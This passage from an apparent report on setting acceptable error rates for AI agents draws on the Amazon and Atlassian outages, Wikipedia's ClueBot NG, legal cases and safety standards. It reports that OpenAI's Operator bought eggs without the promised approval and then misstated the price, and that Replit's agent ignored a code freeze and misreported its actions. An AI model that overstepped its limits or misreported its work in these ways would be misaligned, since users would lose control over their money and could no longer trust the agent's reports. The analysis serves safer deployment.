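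An internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting on 10 March originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting. Roytburg's source for this is the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Whoever removed the reference may have wanted to protect Amazon's AI tools, or to correct a guess that the evidence did not support. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which without the document and the incident records.

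Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated to each other, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is correct, the agent gave wrong information but a person took the damaging action, so the incident would be weak evidence of how often autonomous agents do damage.

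The incident is still relevant to scale because Amazon conceded that its systems had let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Quinn also concludes that one person acting on bad information could disrupt the shop because there were too few safeguards to contain the mistake. The same weakness would have let an agent's wrongful action spread just as far.

Reports of the new rules conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, based on the Financial Times, said that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such requirement existed, and in its own post it denied any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

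Amazon does seem to have tightened its reviews in other ways. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announcing temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

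Amazon's denial and these reports can both be true if the reviews covered every change to the 335 systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Many AI-assisted changes would then have needed extra approval even without a rule about AI. The senior sign-off rule is still disputed, which makes it too uncertain to cite as established Amazon practice.

Whatever its exact terms, a rule limited to 335 systems makes sense for a company of Amazon's size, because two reviews for every change would be expensive and most changes cannot stop millions of people from shopping. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reported in November that Amazon has since changed its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses.

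### Atlassian's deletion of 883 customer sites

Outsiders know little about the recovery in the Amazon cases. An outage at Atlassian in April 2022, which involved no AI agent, is much better documented. Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. Its detailed review (Atlassian, 2022) describes how it deleted the sites of 775 customers and what it took to restore them. The account is the company's own, but it includes many unflattering admissions.

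Atlassian engineers wanted to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. A site contains all the Atlassian products that a customer uses. The team requesting the removal supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs. The API accepted both kinds and gave no warning of whether it was about to delete a site or an app. On 5 April, a script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

Atlassian had the safeguards one would expect of a large company, but none of them caught the mistake:

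- Colleagues had reviewed the script, but they looked at how it called the API and did not check the identifiers.
- Engineers had tested it in staging, where the wrong identifiers did not exist.
- They had also run it on 30 live sites first. This worked because the list for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding and contained the right identifiers.

A staged release works well when the same program does the same thing to each group of customers. With the trial on 30 sites, the program stayed the same, but its input changed between the first group and the second. An agent gets new input with nearly every task, so 30 successful runs are weaker evidence about the next run than they would be for ordinary software.

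Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard process. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then, and someone who connected the complaint with it at once could have prevented nearly 600 more deletions. Atlassian began its major incident process 31 minutes after the complaint, when the script had already finished.

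The script had also deleted contact details and the site addresses that customers needed to submit a support request. Many customers therefore could not report the problem in the usual way, and Atlassian spent days working out whom to contact. This made the wait more harmful, because customers cannot plan around an outage without knowing how long it will last.

### Why restoring customers one by one took longer

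Atlassian restored the first customers on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Its backups let it return a database to any moment in the previous 30 days, and it could switch from a failed data centre to a synchronised copy in one or two minutes. But the synchronised copy receives every change made to the original, including deletions, so it protects against equipment failure but not against deletion.

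Restoring whole databases from backup to their state on the morning of 5 April would have brought back the missing sites. But each database held the data of several customers, and more than 99.6% of Atlassian's customers were still working normally. A full restore would have erased whatever the unaffected customers in those databases had added since. Staff therefore had to extract the deleted customers' records from the backups and put them back into databases that others were using.

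A site was also spread over many systems, with separate stores for users and permissions, attachments, product data and apps from other companies. Atlassian had restored single sites before, but had no automated process for restoring hundreds at once. At first it created a new site for each deleted one, which took about 70 steps, most of them in sequence. Each new site had new identifiers, so staff had to update the records in other systems that held the old ones, and coordinate with the companies that made the apps. A batch of sites took about 48 hours, and at that pace restoring all of them would have taken three weeks.

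On 9 April, Atlassian's staff proposed restoring the original records with their old identifiers. This method removed more than half of the earlier steps and allowed much of the remaining work to run in parallel, so restoring a site took about 12 hours. The old method restored 112 sites, and the new one restored the other 771 between 14 and 17 April. At the peak, hundreds of engineers and support staff worked on the recovery, and the company stopped other changes to its software so that they could concentrate on it.

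Atlassian reported that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. In 57 early cases, staff restored some databases to too early a point, but the company later recovered the missing data. It met its target for how much recent data a recovery may lose but missed its target for how long recovery may take, so nearly all the loss came from waiting.

The outage also shows why a loss estimate should count users and use their average wait. The 112 sites restored first had 53% of the affected users, so on average they had almost eight times as many users as the other sites. The number of customers affected is therefore a poor guide to the number of people affected. The "two weeks" given in many summaries applies only to the customers who waited longest. If each group of users regained access evenly over its restoration period, the average wait was about eight days, and using 14 days for everyone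 would overstate the waiting loss by roughly 70%.

Atlassian's size both caused this loss and limited it. In a company of three people, one team would probably not have sent another the wrong list, and there would have been fewer customers to restore. But such a company could not have assigned hundreds of people to the recovery. After the outage, Atlassian blocked bulk deletions of sites. Atlassian (2022) reported that by November it had reduced the number of services that could perform deletions and was preparing a delay before any site deletion took effect.

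### Whether start-ups can tolerate more error

There is a good argument that a start-up can accept a less reliable agent than a large company can while it is still experimenting. It has fewer customers to harm, and it may fail if it builds its product too slowly. If an agent wipes a prototype that contains only invented data, the developers lose some work, part of which they might soon have rewritten anyway.

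A large company can tolerate as much error as a small one in an experiment of this kind, provided the agent's credential does not also give access to the company's live systems. The errors are tolerable because nobody depends on the result, which is more common in a new company but has little to do with size.

The argument fails once customers rely on the data. A dental practice that cannot see its appointments loses the same £100 an hour whether its supplier has five employees or 5,000. The small supplier causes less total harm because it has fewer customers, but it is less able to pay for that harm and may take longer to repair it. Calling the product a "beta" warns customers to expect faults, but does not reduce their losses if they have already put their bookings into it.

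A small company does have some advantages. It can phone all 60 of its customers in a day, while Atlassian took days to find out whom to contact. It can also switch the agent off and have an employee do 10 tasks a day by hand, which would be impossible with 100,000 tasks. And if an error destroys its only database, it can restore the whole database without overwriting the work of unaffected customers. These advantages shorten the outage only if the company has a recent backup and someone who knows how to use it.

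Even a start-up with paying customers can let an agent make mistakes that are easy to reverse, such as a badly worded draft or a misplaced button on a test page. It has to be much stricter about actions that could delete or corrupt customers' records. It can easily overlook the point at which customers start to depend on the software, because the software may be the same on the day the first customer enters real bookings. The agent will also have the same credential, so if the developers let it delete the database when the database was empty, it will still be able to.

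## What users expect and when they accept later correction

Customers who rely on a supplier's software base their expectations of it partly on what the supplier told them and partly on what they are used to. A deployer needs to know both before letting an agent act first and fix its mistakes afterwards.

### How to find out what users expect

Users' expectations of an agent can come from promises the supplier makes outside the contract, such as on a sales page, in a help article or through a button marked "Undo". Users also form expectations from their own instructions, as when Lemkin expected his code freeze to stop Replit's agent.

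A deployer can collect these statements and rewrite each one as a promise that someone could test. For example, "you stay in control" is too vague to test, so the deployer could replace it with "the agent asks before it places an order". If the deployer can't rewrite a statement this way, it should probably remove that statement from the sales page.

Few users can say whether they would accept one error in 1,000 tasks or only one in 10,000, so it is better to ask them about a concrete case. The deployer might ask a dental receptionist what she would do if the agent moved a patient to the wrong day and she found out the next morning. She might let it go, phone the supplier or cancel the contract. A trial then shows whether users behave as they said they would. The deployer can track how often they undo the agent's work, how soon they report a mistake, and whether they begin to check everything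 it does. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of satisfaction, because users can't complain about errors they haven't noticed. Patients also deserve a say, since they would make a wasted journey if the agent moved their appointment by mistake.

People usually tolerate more mistakes in a draft than in a final action, because they expect to read a draft before using it. This holds only if they do read it. A manager who approves 200 drafted emails in ten minutes can't have read them carefully, so the agent needs to be about as reliable as if it were sending them itself.

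An internal tool can be less reliable than one that serves customers. Employees can learn the tool's weaknesses and know whom to tell when it fails, and their employer pays for the lost time. Customers may not know that an agent handled their request, and they bear some of the losses from its errors. But an internal tool that changes customers' records needs to be as reliable as one that serves customers, even if no customer ever sees it.

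Visible errors annoy people more than hidden ones but often do less damage. If an agent addresses a customer by the wrong name, the customer sees it at once and somebody apologises. If it files an invoice under the wrong supplier, nobody may notice until the accounts fail to add up months later. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of hidden errors, so the deployer has to look for them, for example by checking a random sample of finished tasks.

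### When later correction works

Later correction means letting an action take effect and fixing it afterwards if it was wrong. It works under four conditions:

- Somebody notices the error soon.
- That person, or someone they can reach, has the right and the means to reverse it.
- Reversing it is cheap.
- Nobody has relied on the result in the meantime.

The table applies these conditions to five ordinary errors.

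| Error | Noticed soon? | Right and means to reverse it? | Cheap? | Has anyone relied on it? | Does later correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a correct paragraph from a shared document | Usually, if people can see the history | Yes, any editor | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Refunding £40 to the wrong customer | Perhaps not until someone checks the accounts | Partly: the company may need the customer's cooperation | Chasing the money may cost more than £40 | The customer may have spent it | Yes, if the company can absorb the loss |
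| Emailing a customer the wrong price | Perhaps when the customer replies | The sender can correct the price but not recall the email | Yes, at first | Yes, once the customer orders | Only until the customer acts on it |
| Sending a medical file to a stranger | Perhaps never | No | No | The stranger may read it at once | No |
| Failing to make a hotel booking | Often only on arrival | Yes, while rooms are free | Early on | Yes, the traveller has planned around it | Only if someone checks in time |

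The missed booking does harm because the traveller believes a room is waiting. This harm is easy to misjudge because the agent has changed nothing that needs undoing. Telling the traveller on the day the booking failed would take almost no effort, but by midnight in a full town the message would be useless.

If an agent sends a patient's medical file to a stranger, the company can apologise, pay compensation and ask the stranger to delete the file, but it cannot restore the patient's privacy. The company should therefore check the recipient before the agent sends such a file, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

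Where correction is possible, a deployer can compare its cost with the cost of checking every action first:

cost of later correction per action = error rate × (share caught in time × cost of reversal + share missed × cost of the lasting harm)

Suppose 1% of an agent's £40 refunds are wrong. Staff catch 90% of these errors in time, at £5 each, and the company loses the full £40 on the rest. Errors then cost an average of 0.01 × (0.9 × £5 + 0.1 × £40), or 8.5 pence, per refund. If an employee who costs £18 an hour needs two minutes to check a refund, each check costs 60 pence, so correcting errors later is cheaper. For medical files, suppose only one in 1,000 goes to the wrong person, but each disclosure does £20,000 of harm that nobody can reverse. Errors then cost an average of £20 per file, so a 60-pence check before sending is cheaper.

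These figures are invented, and the comparison is slightly biased against later correction because it assumes the employee catches every error. The lasting harm also has to include what customers and strangers lose, or the company will choose later correction too often.

### ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's vandalism bot

Wikipedia has used later correction on a large scale since 2010. ClueBot NG, a program run by volunteers, scores new edits to the English Wikipedia and reverts those that look like vandalism without waiting for human approval. It is a classifier with one narrow function, much simpler than an agent built on a language model, but it acts on other people's work, and its operators knew from the start that it would sometimes be wrong.

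ClueBot NG's operators set a maximum false-positive rate, and the bot catches as much vandalism as it can within that limit. The false-positive rate is the share of good edits that the bot wrongly reverts. In November 2010 the limit was 0.25%, which one participant in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) described as generally accepted in exchange for removing so much vandalism. The bot's Wikipedia page calls 0.25% an old setting, at which it caught about 55% of vandalism. The page gives the current setting as 0.1%, at which it catches about 40%.

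A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the bot wrongly reverts one in every 1,000 good edits, but the share of its reverts that are wrong can be higher. For illustration, suppose the bot scores 100,000 good edits and 5,000 cases of vandalism. It would revert 100 good edits, so even if it caught all the vandalism, about 2% of its reverts would be wrong.

| Setting | Good edits reverted | Vandalism reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
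|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.25% | 250 | 2,750 | 8.3% |

Moving to the looser setting would remove another 750 cases of vandalism and another 150 good edits. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily people can restore the good edits and how quickly they would have removed the vandalism themselves.

The 40% is probably an old estimate. Samwalton9-WMF (2023), in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, asked why the bot was making fewer reverts. The bot's maintainer, Damian Zaremba, replied that as far as he knew, neither the model nor the thresholds had changed since the bot was approved. Vandals and other editors may have changed their habits in the many years since then, so the bot could now perform better or worse than its page suggests.

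The share of the bot's reverts that somebody later undid gives a rough check. An analysis in the same discussion found that this share had fallen from about 16% in the bot's early days to about 8% in June 2023, which is 12 to 16 a day at 150 to 200 reverts a day. Some of these were not errors, because vandals can undo the bot's reverts too. The figure also leaves out wrong reverts that nobody noticed.

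Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, has tried to exclude vandals from this measure by counting only reverts that a third person undid. In *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator from early 2026, the share was 6.2% for the Simple English Wikipedia's bot and 1.7% for the Romanian Wikipedia's. The other percentages for Simple English imply that its bot made only about 32 reverts in the week studied, so the 6.2% probably represents two reverts. The discussion did not yet include a figure for ClueBot NG.

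The same analysis shows that an error rate expected in one setting may not hold in another. Wikimedia was considering a threshold for its own tool, Automoderator, that it expected to give about 1% errors, based on work with the Indonesian Wikipedia. At this threshold, the tool would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits in a week on the Simple English Wikipedia, where people and bots together had reverted 509. At least 70 of the tool's reverts would therefore have been of edits that the community had left alone. Some of those edits may have been vandalism that everyone missed, but Samwalton9-WMF concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that wiki.

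ClueBot NG meets the four conditions unusually well. Every revert appears in the page's public history, and the bot leaves a message for the person whose edit it removed. Almost any editor can restore the text with a click or two, because Wikipedia keeps the removed version. Anyone who reads the page in the meantime sees the previous version, which is seldom dangerous. The bot also seems to avoid edit wars. Logs for two days in August 2023 list 36 cases in which it left an edit alone because of an earlier revert.

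Even on Wikipedia, restoring wrongly removed text does not always repair the harm. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public good, describes a new user called Ariana who correctly added that the actor Ellie Kemper was voicing a role in a children's series. ClueBot NG removed the sentence and left her an explanation and a link for reporting mistakes. She did not reply, and she added nothing more over the next few days. An experienced editor would have restored the sentence in seconds. A participant in the 2010 trial had already complained that users were discouraged by feeling "prey to a machine" and then facing a difficult appeal.

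A deployer who copies this arrangement should therefore check who has to make the correction. Newcomers are the most likely to have an edit wrongly reverted, because their edits look unusual to the bot, and the least likely to know how to undo the revert. Similarly, if an agent closes support requests by mistake, customers who understand the system will reopen theirs, but others may leave.

### OpenAI Operator and the eggs

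Operator was an agent that used a web browser to do tasks such as booking restaurants and ordering groceries. OpenAI released it as a research preview in January 2025 and warned that it might make mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) told users that the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, "such as submitting an order or sending an email".

*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes how technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To let the agent compare prices, he logged in to his grocery delivery accounts, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. A few minutes after Fowler left his computer, his credit card app notified him that he had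 bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and delivery charges made up the rest. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68.

Fowler's loss was small, he noticed it within minutes, and a refund would have reversed it. The case therefore fit the four conditions for later correction fairly well. If OpenAI had advertised an agent that buys groceries and lets users return them, he might only have been annoyed by the price. But OpenAI had told users that the agent would ask first. Without that promise, a careful user might have removed the saved card or stayed at the computer.

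A broken promise also affects future tasks. Fowler wondered whether the agent was about to go on a bigger shopping spree, and he couldn't rule it out. A user with that worry has to watch every task that involves a saved card, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. This supervision is part of the harm the error causes, and for someone who uses the agent daily, the time it takes could soon be worth more than the original $31.43.

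Like Replit's agent, Operator gave its user a wrong account of what it had done. Fowler learned the real price from his card company. To correct an agent's errors later, users need a record that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a bank alert, an order confirmation from the shop or a log kept by another program.

OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his was not the only case. It didn't say how often this happened. Yash Kumar, an OpenAI employee, told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that the preview could do a lot but also "fails miserably at a lot of things". This was frank, but it doesn't tell users that the approval step in particular might fail. A supplier that knows a safeguard doesn't always work should say so wherever it promises that safeguard.

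### Whether people forgive machines less than humans

Fowler might have forgiven a human assistant more easily for the box of eggs that alarmed him. The best-known experiments on whether people forgive humans more easily than algorithms used statistical forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They received real data on past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with their classmates.

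Dietvorst and his colleagues divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the right answers. Another saw a statistical model's predictions and the right answers, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their pay for the next ten applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

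The model's predictions were worth more than people's own, $1.78 on average against $1.38, yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions. Participants' confidence in their own predictions differed much less between groups. It averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

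Two of the other studies used a task in which the model had a larger advantage. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing how the model performed still made them less likely to choose it. The effect was clear in the larger study, which had 1,036 participants. In the smaller one, which had 410, it was no longer statistically significant when Dietvorst and colleagues excluded people who had seen both sets of predictions but had not seen the model do better.

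In another study, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. The same effect appeared, so pride in their own judgment does not fully explain it. Participants chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's predictions than when it was their own, though this compares two separate experiments.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the model's errors differed from those an agent might make. The forecasting model earned $1.78 out of a possible $10 and was correct to within five percentiles less than a fifth of the time, so participants saw it miss repeatedly. A user whose agent handles 2,000 tasks correctly and then deletes a file has a very different experience. The model also took no actions and didn't fail to do anything it had promised. The experiments support the claim that people can abandon a better machine after seeing it err, but they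 don't show how many errors an agent may make before its users leave.

Later work suggests the effect is less general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. This is a small effect. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people dealing with a human would respond more favourably than the average person dealing with an AI. They argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly and often comes from how studies are designed.

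*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another meta-analysis, offers an explanation of when people prefer AI to a human. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people must both think the AI is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. People may therefore accept an agent that sorts invoices more readily than one that answers a complaint about a funeral booking, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

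There is less evidence on agents specifically. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from over 119,000 people and treated AI both as a tool and as an agent that makes some decisions itself. They found that acceptance depended on factors including the AI's capability, its role and how human it seemed. But a deployer needs to know whether people will keep an agent after it has made a serious mistake, which is different from whether they are willing to use one.

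Research suggests two ways to keep users' trust after an error. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. Showing people that an algorithm could learn reduced their aversion.

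A deployer could therefore let users adjust what the agent did and tell them what has changed since an error. Many agents will repeat a mistake in the next conversation unless a developer alters their instructions, tools or permissions, so an apology that promises improvement misleads users if no such change has been made.

### What the law adds

Users' willingness to accept a later correction doesn't determine who must pay for the error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a customer who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay.

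Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told the customer, and that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy on another page of the airline's website. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the website and the customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

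Later correction clearly failed in this case. The airline could have corrected the chatbot's answer at almost no cost until the customer bought his ticket. Once he had relied on the answer and flown, the airline could remedy the error only by compensating him.

The decision is narrow. It does not bind other courts, and the tribunal based it on negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that someone reasonably relies on. The chatbot only gave information. Air Canada also failed to provide the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that provides them might do better. Even so, a company that lets an agent issue refunds or cancel bookings should not expect to escape liability by treating the agent as a separate party.

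Every US state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" can undo the resulting transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The term covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, including an ordinary online shop.

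Suppose a customer means to order one lamp but types 11, and the shop's system accepts the order without showing a confirmation page. She can cancel if she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps and has not used or benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions. The requirements to act promptly and not to have used the lamps closely resemble the conditions for later correction.

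The rule would probably not have helped Fowler. It covers errors that individuals make when dealing with someone else's agent, but Fowler's own agent placed the order. He could argue that the agent's mistake should count as his, but a checkout page that shows the order before payment gives a chance to correct it. The Act also recognises contracts that electronic agents make even when no person has reviewed them. His better complaint was against OpenAI, which had told him that Operator would ask.

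This part of section 10 also does not protect a company from its own agent's errors. If a shop's agent sells a £900 laptop for £9, the shop has to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. Under that law, the result may depend on whether the buyer should have realised that the price was wrong.

In a later American case, *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied software that employers used to screen applicants. The court accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly handed it part of the work of rejecting applicants. This early ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, and it rests on employment discrimination law, so it gives a customer little help in recovering the cost of an accidental purchase or a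 deleted file from the maker of an AI agent.

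## How to set an acceptable error rate

An acceptable error rate is the highest frequency of wrongful actions of a stated severity at which a deployer may still use an agent in a given setting. The deployer can calculate an upper limit on this rate from the loss it expects from one error, but for some losses no rate is low enough.

### The break-even rule

Suppose one unattended run of an agent brings a benefit b, a wrongful action costs L, and the probability of a wrongful action in a run is p. The average gain per run is b − pL, which is positive only while

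p < b/L

If a run that goes wrong also brings no benefit, the average gain is (1 − p)b − pL and the limit becomes b/(b + L). This makes little difference when L is much larger than b. With b = $5 and L = $500, the limit moves from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101.

In an invented example, an agent deletes expired records from a company's database, and each run saves $5 of an employee's time. A wrongful action deletes records the company still needs.

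| Cost of one wrongful action (L) | What might happen | Highest p | Wrongful actions at that rate, with 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | An employee restores a few records from a copy | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| $50,000 | Customers cannot use the service for a day | 1 in 10,000 | One every 10 days |
| $5 million | Nobody can recover the records | 1 in 1 million | One every 2.7 years |

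An agent that goes wrong once in 5,000 runs would be well within the limit in the first row, but its error rate would be twice the limit in the second row and 200 times the limit in the third.

At the limit, the agent only breaks even, so a deployer should usually aim for a lower error rate. Suppose an employee can check each run for $1 and would catch every wrongful deletion. Running the agent unattended is then better only if pL is below $1, which for L = $500 means an error rate below 1 in 500. At error rates between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100, the agent still makes money unattended but would make more with the checks.

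A run can also go wrong in several ways, and the same $5 has to cover all of them. An agent that only just met all three limits in the table would lose an average of $5 per run to each kind of error, or $15 in total. The deployer should therefore add up the average losses:

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ < b

Any mistake in estimating L carries over to the limit. If the true loss is ten times the estimate, the limit is ten times too loose. When estimates of L vary widely, it is safer to use one from the high end.

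### Where the rule fails

The rule compares averages, so it assumes that the deployer can absorb a bad run and benefit from later ones. That assumption is false if one error would close the business. Suppose the agent in the example causes a $5 million loss once in 2 million runs. The average loss is $2.50 per run, which leaves a gain of $2.50, or about $900,000 a year at 1,000 runs a day. But the chance of at least one such loss is about 17% in a year and 60% in five years. A company with $1 million in reserves would probably go bankrupt after one such loss and miss the later gains included in the average.

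Such a company might also count only its own losses when it applies the rule. It can't lose more than the $1 million it has, so it would set L at $1 million and accept an error rate of 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in a million. Its customers and creditors would bear the other $4 million of the loss. The less a company could pay, the higher the error rate it would accept.

Counting outsiders' losses in L corrects the calculation but doesn't make the result fair. The drivers who came to collect their cars from PocketOS's customers gained nothing from the time PocketOS's agent had saved. Money can compensate some outsiders, but if an agent discloses a patient's medical file, no saving at the clinic makes up for it.

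The rule also treats scattered errors the same as errors that affect many runs at once. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 runs a night, each wrongful action costs $500, and p is 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about ten runs go wrong each night and the company loses about $5,000. But the errors might all have one cause, such as a date format that the agent misreads on one night in 1,000, spoiling every run that night. The error rate and the average loss are the same, but the company loses $5 million in one night. It could lose even more if its staff need weeks to repair 10,000 errors, as happened on a smaller scale at Atlassian.

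### A cap on the worst loss

These cases need both an acceptable error rate and a cap on what one error, or one batch of errors with the same cause, may cost, however rare it is. The cap should be no higher than the company could pay from its reserves and insurance while also compensating the outsiders it harmed. Harm that money can't repair needs a cap of zero, so the agent must not be able to cause it on its own.

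Software can cap the losses from an agent's errors. If a credential lets the agent delete at most 100 records an hour, each wrongly deleted record costs $500, and staff need two hours to notice a mistake, the worst loss is about $100,000.

A very low error rate is a poor substitute for a cap because the company could never confirm it by testing. At 1,000 runs a day, keeping the chance of ruin below 1 in 1,000 a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 365 million. The company can check a cap by inspecting the agent's permissions and trying to exceed them.

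Researchers at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, have developed a method for deciding whether an organisation can use an agent (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *READY or Not*). The method looks for the cheapest arrangement of human review that meets a target for reliability. The deployer can add a separate limit on severe losses, such as a limit on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. If none of the arrangements considered meets both requirements, the method approves none.

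In one study, 16 agent systems audited patients' records across 750 cases. Two systems, based on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, gave the right answer in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when working alone. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. Agents with nearly the same error rate can therefore need different amounts of supervision, so it makes sense to set the acceptable error rate for the agent and its reviewers combined.

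The 76% target illustrates the method but is too low for a hospital, since about one audit in four would still be wrong. A limit on severe losses is also weak if the deployer estimates those losses from test cases, because a sample of 750 will almost certainly not include an error that happens once in a million runs. A cap enforced through permissions does not depend on which errors appear in the sample.

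### Error budgets for frequent, repairable errors

For small errors, a deployer can borrow the error budget from software operations, which is the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the procedure. Product managers set a target, such as 99.9% availability, and a monitoring system measures how the service performs. Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), this target allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Developers may release new versions until they have used up the budget, and then they stop and work on reliability.

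Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a target of 99.99%. This method also suits agents, because a deployer can count their runs. If an agent files 20,000 invoices a month and the deployer accepts 0.5% in the wrong folder, the error budget is 100 misfiled invoices a month. If the agent has misfiled 80 by the tenth of the month, its developers can postpone a planned new tool and look for the cause.

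The budget accepts some failure because preventing all of it costs too much. In a talk reproduced in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives (Google)*, a speaker cites the founder of Google's reliability team as saying that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything. Google says that one further step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before, while users may not notice the difference because their own internet connections fail 0.01% to 1% of the time. In one of Google's examples, a service that earns $1 million would gain only $900 by moving from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900.

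When an agent has used up its error budget, the deployer should halt releases and also give the agent fewer tasks or have people check more of its work. Halting releases works for ordinary software because new versions are a common cause of failure, but an agent can keep making errors even if nobody changes it, because its input keeps changing.

Error budgets don't suit rare, permanent losses. Google compares a contacts app that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The two faults may produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down if it were exposing private contacts.

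An error budget also gives no warning before the first error when errors are rare. An agent with a limit of 1 in a million and 1,000 runs a day has a budget of 0.09 wrongful actions per quarter. The count stays at zero, perhaps for years, until the first error takes it to eleven times the budget. By then the records are already gone. Counting the wrongful actions that an approval gate blocked would give an earlier warning, because these attempts may be frequent enough to show a trend.

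### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

Safety engineers have long had to set acceptable rates for failures that are too rare and too harmful to learn from by trial and error. Many use IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each limiting how often the protection may fail.

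The unit for an acceptable error rate depends on how often the equipment needs its protection. If that is no more than once a year (low demand), engineers use the probability that the protection fails when needed. If it is more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives figures for both.

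| Level | Low demand: chance of failure when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly figure as time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

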